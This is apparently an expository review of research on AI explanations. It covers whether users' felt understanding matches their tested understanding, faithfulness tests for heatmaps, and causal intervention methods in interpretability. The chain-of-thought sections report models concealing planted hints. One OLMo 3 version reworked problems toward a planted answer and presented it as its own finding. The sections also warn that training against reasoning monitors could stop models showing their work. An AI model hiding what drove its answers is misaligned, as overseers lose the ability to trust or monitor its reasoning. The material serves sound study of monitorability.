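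People who seldom used explanation tools gained most from the texts, perhaps because they had the most to learn or were the least able to notice what a text left out. A statistical analysis linked nearly all of the increase in trust to the increase in felt understanding. This makes the missing test more serious, because the extra trust had little basis if the understanding was an illusion. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text might produce such an illusion, and they recommend that designers also use comprehension checks and error-finding tasks.

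### Whether people who feel they understand do better

An explanation might lead everyone to overrate their understanding, while the people who understand most still give the highest ratings. To find out, we have to compare individuals. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, while controlling how accurate the explanations were.

Researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that an "AI" had sorted into two classes. To each line, the researchers had added a peak for one class or a valley for the other, among random ups and downs of about the same size. A heatmap marked the part of the line that had supposedly determined its class, but did not show whether that part was a peak or a valley. Participants practiced on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

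There was no real model. The researchers had made up the rule, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be and could shift the heatmap away from the right place by a chosen amount:

| Heatmap on the right place | Average correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

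Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. When the heatmaps were only 55 or 70 per cent on target, most people scored close to what guessing would give, and nobody scored above 75 per cent. Although almost nobody in these two groups could do the task, 37 and 40 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of the group with perfect heatmaps.

Participants also rated how satisfying, detailed and complete the heatmaps were, using statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that many studies use. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with correct predictions (0.24 at most). This suggests that a questionnaire can give consistent results without measuring what people can do.

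Analyzing each group separately gives a different result. Among people with perfect heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings did predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. This resembles Trout's claim that the feeling of understanding is a valid cue only when the explanation is accurate.

The evidence for this result is weaker than it seems, though. If everyone in a group guesses, their scores on 20 questions will still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With the two worst heatmaps, the standard deviation was 12.5 and 13.1 points, so most of the differences between people were luck, and no rating could have tracked them. The group with heatmaps 85 per cent on target is more informative, because its standard deviation was 17.9 points. Some people in that group had learned more than others, and most of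 the ratings still did not track who had. Baer and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

A second study suggests that a feeling of understanding can be unreliable even when the explanation is accurate. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested 200 people on a simple program that adds up scores for the words in a restaurant review and calls the total positive or negative. The program made systematic mistakes, such as treating "Wasn't good..." as positive. Some participants saw a heatmap or bar chart that showed exactly how much each word had counted. Everyone studied 20 examples, predicted how the program would classify new sentences, and rated how predictable it was.

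The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05. People felt the program was more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, though both gave the same information and people predicted equally well with either. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got worse, but they did not feel any less able to predict. However, in a more flexible statistical analysis that also accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, and people who trusted it more predicted it worse.

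Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own opinion of each review and mistook that opinion for knowledge of the program. Their earlier experiment with made-up shapes fits this idea. Participants had no opinion about which class an orange triangle belonged in, and they felt more able to predict the system when they had seen more examples or more consistent ones. These differences between versions of the system accounted for a quarter of the variation in their ratings. So the feeling can follow the evidence when people have no opinions of their own to rely on, but loan applicants reading about a lender's model do have opinions about loans.

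People can also underestimate how much an explanation has helped them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their test results but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood it. *Better Together?* (2024) cites another in which people who got no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who got a faithful one. The paper suggests that an explanation can make people judge their understanding more strictly by showing them how much there is to know. Such an explanation would count as a failure if it were judged by users' ratings of their own understanding.

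Explanations also do not reliably improve users' test results. The 2022 survey reports that Wang and Yin found gains from feature attributions and from counterfactual explanations, which show what change would alter a decision. Sixt and colleagues found no method better than showing examples of each class. Hase and Bansal found that, of the methods they tried, only LIME helped, and only with data in tables. They also asked users whether each explanation showed why the system made its prediction, and the answers did not predict how well users did on the test.

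We would learn more from a meta-analysis that pooled correlations between felt and tested understanding than from any of these studies alone. Haag's meta-analysis, which Schuff and colleagues discuss, instead pools measures of how well people perform tasks with the help of a model and its explanations. It finds no significant difference between types of explanation. Until someone pools the correlations, the safest reading is that the relation between felt and tested understanding is usually weak and varies with the task, the accuracy of the explanation and when people give their ratings.

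### How to design a better test

A good test would compare three groups: one given the real explanation, one given a placebic explanation of similar length, and one given none. Shymanski and colleagues had all three. We need the placebic group to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being told something, and the group with no explanation to tell whether a bad explanation is useless or harmful. Baer and colleagues could not tell whether their worst heatmaps gave people no useful information or drew their attention away from the right place, because everyone in their study had a heatmap.

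It would help to add a fourth group that gets a convincing but false explanation, such as "low income" for the lender that refuses people by postcode. If this group's sense of understanding is as strong as that of the group given the true explanation, the feeling isn't a sign that an explanation is accurate. Researchers can do this only with a model they have built or tested themselves, because they must know what its decisions depend on.

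Participants should then predict the model's output for new cases, which the researchers have to choose carefully. If we gave people the £25,000 rule and tested them on randomly chosen applicants to that lender, they would get about 94 per cent right, and the false explanation would look excellent. If we instead tested them on equal numbers of low and higher earners, with half of each group from listed postcodes, people who relied on the rule would get 50 per cent right, the same as guessing. This is because the rule is wrong about higher earners from listed postcodes, whom the model refuses, and about low earners from elsewhere, whom it approves.

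The cases should also include some that the model gets wrong. If a program that judges reviews were always right, a person could predict its answers just by reading the reviews, without understanding the program. Someone who correctly predicts that it will call "Wasn't good..." positive has learned something about how it works. If an explanation is meant to help people decide when to rely on a model, researchers should report separately how many right and wrong answers people accept, because an overall score can hide a tendency to accept everything.

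People should rate their understanding before they see their scores, because afterwards their ratings may only reflect those scores. The groups also need to be large enough. Baer and colleagues calculated that with 50 people in each group they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Many of the differences in Palod and colleagues' study were smaller, and their groups were half the size.

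People can predict well without knowing the reason. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80 per cent of the lines correctly with a perfect heatmap, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words, so it is better to ask what-if questions as well, such as whether the lender would approve the refused applicant at the same address on £60,000 a year.

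## Whether convincing explanations match what the model does

A user study can show that an explanation pleased or helped people, but not that it accurately described the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output) from plausibility (how convincing it is to people). Both terms were already in use, but many researchers confused them or didn't say which they were measuring.

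One of their examples is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones people wrote. Its explanations will probably sound reasonable, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the model does. If a judge reads one alongside a prediction that an offender will commit another crime and takes it for the model's actual reasoning, the result could be worse than having no explanation.

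Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. For example, a tool could highlight random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, but the highlighting would never show what the model had relied on.

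### Removing what an explanation names

The usual test of faithfulness is to remove whatever the explanation names from the input and see whether the output changes. Suppose an opaque credit model gives an applicant a 90 per cent probability of default. One tool attributes this to her income and another to her postcode. To test each explanation, we replace the entry it names with a typical one and run the model again. Then we restore that entry, make all the others typical, and run the model once more.

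| Entry the explanation names | Original form | Named entry replaced | Only named entry kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 88% | 15% |
| Postcode | 90% | 30% | 85% |

Replacing the postcode lowers the probability by 60 points, while replacing the income lowers it by only 2. Researchers call this drop comprehensiveness, and a larger drop indicates a more faithful explanation. A second measure, sufficiency, is how closely the named entry alone reproduces the output. The postcode alone gives a probability 5 points below the original, and the income alone gives one 75 points below. The postcode explanation is therefore more faithful on both measures, even if the applicant finds the income explanation more convincing.

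These tests are interventions of Woodward's kind. Replacing one entry at a time also fails here when a refusal is overdetermined. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the rest.

With images, researchers usually remove pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them and record how fast the model's confidence falls. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that removing the top 20 per cent of pixels lowered one network's confidence by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but another's by at most 0.14. The two networks had different kinds of heatmap, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the heatmaps rather than the networks.

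### What to put in the gap

The main weakness of removal tests is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model was trained on. If we paint a black square over a dog's head, the network's confidence may fall because the head mattered, or because none of the training pictures had a black square in them.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 kinds of heatmap on more than 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the heatmaps depended heavily on whether the gaps in the photographs were filled with a single value, random noise or something else. The researchers also proved that the best kind of heatmap can change with the filling even for very simple models.

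For example, suppose a model adds its first input to three times its second. With inputs of 10 and 1, the output is 13. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first seems more important. But adding 0.5 to the first input raises the output by 0.5, and adding 0.5 to the second raises it by 1.5, so the second seems more important. Both results are correct, because the first test measures the effect of removing an input and the second measures the effect of changing it slightly. A heatmap that shows one of these effects accurately may do badly on a test of the other.

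Picard and colleagues also found that the fillings that removed the most information tended to produce the strangest images, though a filling designed for the particular network eased this trade-off. Networks confidently classified even images made entirely of filling.

The choice of what fills the removed regions can hide real differences between heatmaps. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heatmaps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked out regions, the heatmaps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, where lower is better, and a random ordering of regions scored 0.355. When they instead excluded the regions from the network's calculations, the random ordering scored 0.512 and the two best heatmaps scored 0.336. Most of the heatmaps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases but differed considerably in faithfulness, so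 a radiologist could not have picked out the faithful ones by eye.

Testing an explanation by removing parts of the input is harder still with language models. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that deleting a comma can change a language model's answer, and that the same input can produce different answers on different runs. A model may also still give a verdict on a review after experimenters have deleted every word that expresses an opinion. They accept that this last result can count against an explanation. If the answer stays the same without the words that supposedly produced it, those words were probably not the reason.

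Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples to every method, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heatmaps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change considerably.

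Two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same heatmaps throughout the test. GradCAM passed, as did simple gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down.

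Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten 0, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Someone who sees the bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline came from the photograph.

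Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputed what these failures show, because the test pictures mostly contained one centred object. A random network, like a trained one, may respond mainly to that object, so accurate heatmaps of the two could look alike. They made pictures containing a digit and often a shape, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object for each network, and these heatmaps looked different from a random network's.

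Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that heatmaps of pure noise do very well on the weight test, because one random pattern doesn't resemble another. They also found that Guided Backprop did better than simple gradients when the researchers covered regions of a picture with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore part of a picture, that part cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same.

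Some of the resemblance arises simply because methods that multiply their scores by the input carry the input's pattern into the heatmap, as Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They also found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the sanity checks necessary but not sufficient. The principle behind them is hard to dispute, since a heatmap that would be the same for any network cannot explain a particular network. But Yona and Greenfeld's pictures show that a method can fail the checks on one task and pass them on another, so a single failure is not enough to reject the method.

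*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heatmaps for a program that detects AI-made images against controls such as a uniform map, which contains no information about the picture. No heatmap beat the best control at pointing to the edited part of an image, because the edits tended to be near the centre. This result partly reflects the choice of images, but without the controls, the heatmaps might have seemed to be finding the edits.

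### Training explanations to look right

Developers sometimes try to make convincing explanations match what a model does by training the model to have plausible ones. They mark the part of each picture that ought to matter, then penalise the model during training when its heatmap highlights anything else, hoping that the model will come to rely on the marked part.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. They added misleading clues, such as a coloured square in the corner that appeared with a particular type of garment in up to 95 per cent of the training pictures. The networks learned to use the clues, and their accuracy fell when the experimenters assigned the clues at random.

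Penalising the heatmaps increased the share of highlighting that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the networks on versions of the pictures that showed only the garment raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it did less to make the heatmaps plausible. This training helped most when the clue was easy to cut out, as the square was, and less when the clue was a tint over the whole picture.

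The experimenters measured faithfulness, which they call fidelity, separately by altering pixels. In one case, a combination of training methods made a network more accurate, less reliant on the coloured square and more likely to have heatmaps centred on the garment. But the heatmaps also became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the highlighting had moved towards the garment more than the network's reliance had. A heatmap highlighting the square would have looked wrong to a viewer, but it would have been faithful to the original network, which relied more on the square.

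Fidelity rose in some of their experiments and fell in others. Neither plausibility nor accuracy reliably predicted whether it would rise or fall, so fidelity has to be measured separately. The fidelity test has the usual weakness of tests that alter images, but two different ways of altering them led to similar conclusions.

A well-meaning lender could make this mistake. If it penalised its model whenever the attributions gave weight to postcodes, the model might still refuse people because of their postcodes, while the attributions gave weight to their income instead.

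### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

A language model's written explanation, which might seem an alternative to a heatmap, can leave out something that influenced the model's answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that pushed models towards particular answers. The models wrote explanations that justified those answers without mentioning the cues.

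Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models hints and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged them. According to a summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time, but this figure is rough because the rate varied with the model and the kind of hint.

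Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tried a similar test on eleven more recent models. They planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of data accompanying a difficult science question. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. They counted how often each model chose the planted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. These are percentages of all the questions, not of the answers that followed a hint, so we can't compare them directly with the earlier 20 per cent.

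Disclosure also depends on how a hint reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences and asked for opinions, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees. They then looked for reasoning that stated a decision to suit the user. If f is the proportion of answers that follow the preference, and s the proportion of those answers whose reasoning states the decision, then

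proportion that follow the preference without saying so = f(1 − s).

If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those disclose it, 20 per cent of all answers follow it without disclosing it. On every model, this proportion was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, than when the same text was in the user's message. Telling models to credit their sources narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed the influence of information in the user's message less often.

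Some of these answers might have matched the user's preference anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the information, but they did not test whether the preference caused each remaining answer.

The written reasoning may also lack information that the model has before it starts to write. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small programs that make predictions from a model's internal numbers. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of a hint as accurately as a language model that read the full reasoning did. This doesn't show that the numbers caused the answer, which would require changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

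### Why text can convince without being accurate

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a language model explains an answer, it only produces more text, in the same way that it produced the answer, without inspecting its weights or retracing its calculations. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain. When a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real, ChatGPT replied as if it had checked, saying that the case was real and could be found in legal databases.

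Sarkar concludes that a model's explanation cannot reflect information about the process that led to its answer if the model cannot access that information. But when an explanation follows an answer in the same conversation, the network can still use some of the values it calculated while reading the question, so some information about what led to the answer could affect the explanation. Harry Mayne and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour.

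But training does little to make models use such information accurately. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers train language models to be coherent and helpful, and that the models also tend to agree with users. People can tell whether an explanation is clear and agreeable, but usually not whether it correctly describes what the network does. Training on people's ratings of explanations can therefore favour unfaithful ones, much as a lender does if it keeps whichever explanation satisfies the most customers.

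### When a model needs its written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it can use that text to reach its answer, which it cannot do with an explanation it writes afterwards. But it may not use the reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answers often stayed the same.

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a task takes more calculation than a model can do without writing anything down, some of the work has to appear in its written reasoning. On easier tasks, the written reasoning may only justify an answer the model found without it.

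Dhoot and colleagues tested this by making the hints harder to use. Instead of giving the planted answer as C, a hint might give it as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when the sum of the two letters' numbers is divided by 4. Counting from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for C. With hints like this, most models rarely followed the hint without showing the calculation. They did so about as often as they chose the planted answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the excess over the no-hint rate fell from 38 percentage points to 5.

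This is good evidence that written reasoning can be informative, but the experiment can't show whether the models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out or because writing out the calculation made them less willing to follow them. Models also differ in how much they can do without writing. On problems that involved multiplying large numbers, writing out the working raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. If later models can do more without writing, their written reasoning may become less informative about tasks of the same difficulty.

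Models often wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. Whatever the model and type of hint, they followed the hint without showing the calculation at most 30 per cent of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this, and warn that models could stop doing it if developers trained them against a program that monitors their reasoning.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

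These tests mostly count omissions, so a defender of written reasoning can reply, drawing on Lewis, that an explanation can be correct without being complete. For example, a model might accurately report a calculation it performed but not mention that a hint also influenced its answer.

Here too, whether an omission matters depends on the contrast. Suppose a model answers C without a hint and B with one. If we ask why it chose B instead of C, the hint made the difference, so reasoning that leaves it out does not answer the question, even if every sentence in it is true. If we ask only how someone could arrive at B, the same reasoning might be a good answer.

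Some of the reasoning not only omits the hint but also misreports how the model reached its answer. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of its training. An early version often worked out the right answer, noticed that it differed from the planted one, and wrote that it would give the planted answer anyway. After further training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, the model followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it was more likely to conceal this, and it sometimes reworked the problem until it reached the planted answer, then presented that answer as its own finding. The evidence comes from a single family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

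The rates also depend on what counts as disclosure. In the final version of OLMo 3, 76 per cent of the reasoning that the experimenters classed as concealing the hint mentioned the data that contained it, but did not state that the answer relied on that data. Gema and colleagues draw a similar distinction, because a model can mention a user's politics without stating that it has tailored its answer to them. Models will therefore seem more open if a test counts any mention than if it requires a statement that the answer relied on the information.

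### Judging explanations by their use

Current tests of faithfulness suit language models badly, so Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging models' explanations of themselves by their usefulness, meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. A model could put the output of a technical tool into plain words, give a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis, or offer a group several points of view. They suggest testing such uses by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations.

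They do not propose replacing faithfulness with usefulness, and they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But they also recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. These positions are hard to reconcile unless we ask what the person is relying on.

A doctor who reads that a scan shows a fluid-filled cyst can check the scan. If the cyst is there, the argument is useful even if the model based its diagnosis on something else. But "low income" is useful to the loan applicant only if a higher income would change the model's decision.

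## What causal experiments on models can and cannot establish

We can find out whether a higher income would change a lender's decision just by changing the income on the form. Researchers who have the model itself can also test claims about how it reaches its decisions by changing the values inside it while it runs. If an explanation passed enough of these tests, it might not matter whether it gave anyone a sense of understanding.

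Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do, as the search for explanations with four properties:

1. They are model-level, so they explain the network itself and not the system around it. An explanation that relies on reading a chatbot's written reasoning is about the system.
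2. They are ontic, which means that they refer to things that are really in the network. A rule of thumb that only helps people predict the network doesn't qualify.
3. They are causal-mechanistic, tracing without gaps how each step leads to the next.
4. They are falsifiable, so they make predictions that could turn out wrong.

This definition does not require an explanation to satisfy anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want people to understand the results, but treat this as a separate matter. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, and say that the field cannot succeed unless this is true.

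They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The £25,000 rule is fairly faithful behaviourally, since it matches 94 per cent of the lender's decisions, but it is not explanatorily faithful, because the model looks up a postcode and the rule has no such step.

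Unlike other scientists, researchers who study neural networks can measure every internal value exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and change any value they like. Lillicrap and Kording's experts had the same access and still could not say how their network told cats from dogs, so the hard part is working out which values matter and what they represent.

### Copying a value from one run to another

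*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic experiment with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and store the values of one component. They then run it on the second prompt and overwrite that component with the stored values. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

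The same technique can test a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation. Suppose a network receives four shapes. It should output "yes" if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. Our hypothesis is that it first works out whether the first pair match, and holds the answer in a particular group of units. We can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on circle, circle, square, star. Only the first pair match, so it outputs "no".
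2. Run it on circle, star, square, square. Only the last pair match, so it outputs "no" again. Record the values in the group of units.
3. Run the first input again, overwriting the group with the recorded values.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched, and output "yes".

This is a demanding test because neither original run produced a "yes". In the landmark example, by contrast, a component that only passed on the finished answer would also have produced "Paris".

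One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts.

### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. It relates a network to a simpler algorithm, such as "compare the first pair, compare the last pair, then compare the two answers". To connect them, we need a mapping, usually written τ, that translates the network's internal states into states of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out two conditions, which they take from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network, and interventions must have matching effects:

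τ(network after a change) = algorithm after the corresponding change.

The strictest kind of mapping assigns each step of the algorithm to a separate set of units. But networks often spread one concept over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts, so researchers usually let the mapping recombine the units first. One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains the mapping to make as many swaps as possible produce the result the algorithm predicts.

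Researchers can't try every possible change to a model's internal values, so they test a sample, using values that real inputs produce. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write that an accuracy of 100 per cent makes the algorithm a faithful explanation under the interventions performed, but that such a score is uncommon in practice.

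### Units that seem to stand for something

Researchers often form a hypothesis about a unit by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what those inputs have in common. Before any testing, they rely heavily on a sense of understanding.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the sentences that most activated units in BERT, a language model from Google, across different collections of text. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle, and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who had looked only at the Quora questions might have concluded that the unit stood for song titles.

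Two people independently judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a single unit, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. But both also found one in 82 per cent of the sets that scored highest on random combinations of units, although there was no reason to think these combinations represented anything. Across the study's four text collections, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

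Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar internal values. The ten sentences that score highest on any combination of those values therefore tend to resemble each other. Each collection also covers only a narrow part of English. The patterns were real but were not evidence of what the unit did in general.

This study involved no interventions, and an intervention might have exposed the mistake. But an intervention shows only what happens with the inputs we choose. If we tested unit 221 only on questions about music, the song hypothesis might still seem correct.

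Some researchers are now more optimistic about interpreting single units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can understand most units even in models with trillions of parameters. He blames design flaws in an early image network for much of the field's pessimism, and reports that with ordinary improvements 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer are easily interpretable. To judge what this figure shows, we would also need to know what percentage of random combinations of units people find easily interpretable.

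### An effect by a route the model does not use

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number from input to output. It has three internal units. H1 and H3 both equal the input, and H2 is always 0. The output is 2 × H2 + H3, so H1 has no effect on it, and the input reaches it only through H3.

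Suppose we wrongly believe that the sum of H1 and H2 carries the number. To test this, we run the network on 1 and overwrite the sum with its value for an input of 5. The usual method makes the smallest overall change that achieves this, so it adds 2 to each unit:

| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with H1 + H2 raised to 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

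The output is 5, as our false hypothesis predicted. H1 differed between the two inputs, but it cannot affect the output. By changing H1 and H2 together, we opened a route through H2, which can affect the output. The network never uses this route on its own, because H2 normally has the same value for every input. Makelov and colleagues call such a route dormant.

The effect of raising H1 + H2 by 4 depends on how we raise it. If we add all 4 to H1, the output stays at 1, and if we add all 4 to H2, it rises to 9. So "the output depends on H1 + H2" is not yet a definite causal claim.

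Makelov and colleagues think they found the same thing in GPT-2, an early language model. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody, GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary". They could shift its preference towards "John" by changing one combination of values in a middle layer, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. They also found a combination elsewhere in the model that did seem to represent the order of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They therefore do not reject the method, but they want more evidence than the effect on the output.

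Wu and colleagues reply that these are facts about how networks represent things, not illusions. They also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used to detect an illusion. The test removes whatever part of a combination the next layer ignores, repeats the intervention with the remainder, and classifies the original as illusory if most of the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues apply it to H3, which does carry the number. Changing H3 from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but using only the remainder gives 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies H3 as illusory.

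That calculation does not rescale the remainder, but Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' own procedure rescales it to a standard length. With rescaling, the tiny network's output is 5 again and H3 passes, but so does the misleading sum of H1 and H2. The test therefore fails to separate them with or without rescaling. This network is an unusually hard case, though, because it has only one output and only one combination of its units can affect that output.

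Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. In the middle layers, at most 4.2 per cent of the swaps made GPT-2 give the predicted name, though it gets 91.6 per cent of such sentences right when nothing is swapped. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on how far the swaps shifted the model's preference between the two names. Wu and colleagues read the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure, and say they routinely get much higher scores, such as about 85 per cent in a study of another model.

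The low score weakens the evidence that dormant routes have misled anyone about a real model, but the tiny network still shows that they could. Whether to call the result an illusion depends on the question. Raising H1 and H2 by 2 each is a correct way to make the network output 5, but it is the wrong explanation of why the network output 5 when it received 5, because H2 was 0 at the time.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

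Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of the many ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These methods always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

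The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with a method and looking for units whose values they could swap with perfect accuracy. They tested only two methods but found 159 places where one or the other fitted, and each fitted at least once.

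Larger networks made the problem worse. As the number of units in each layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of readings but did not solve the problem. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, but think someone would have to show why.

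Some of these explanations may be compatible, because a network can contain several routes to the same answer, just as an applicant's form can contain two facts that would each get her refused. A circuit that produces the output on its own is sufficient for it, but may not be what produces it when the rest of the network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. But redundancy can't explain why a single circuit can be interpreted in hundreds of ways.

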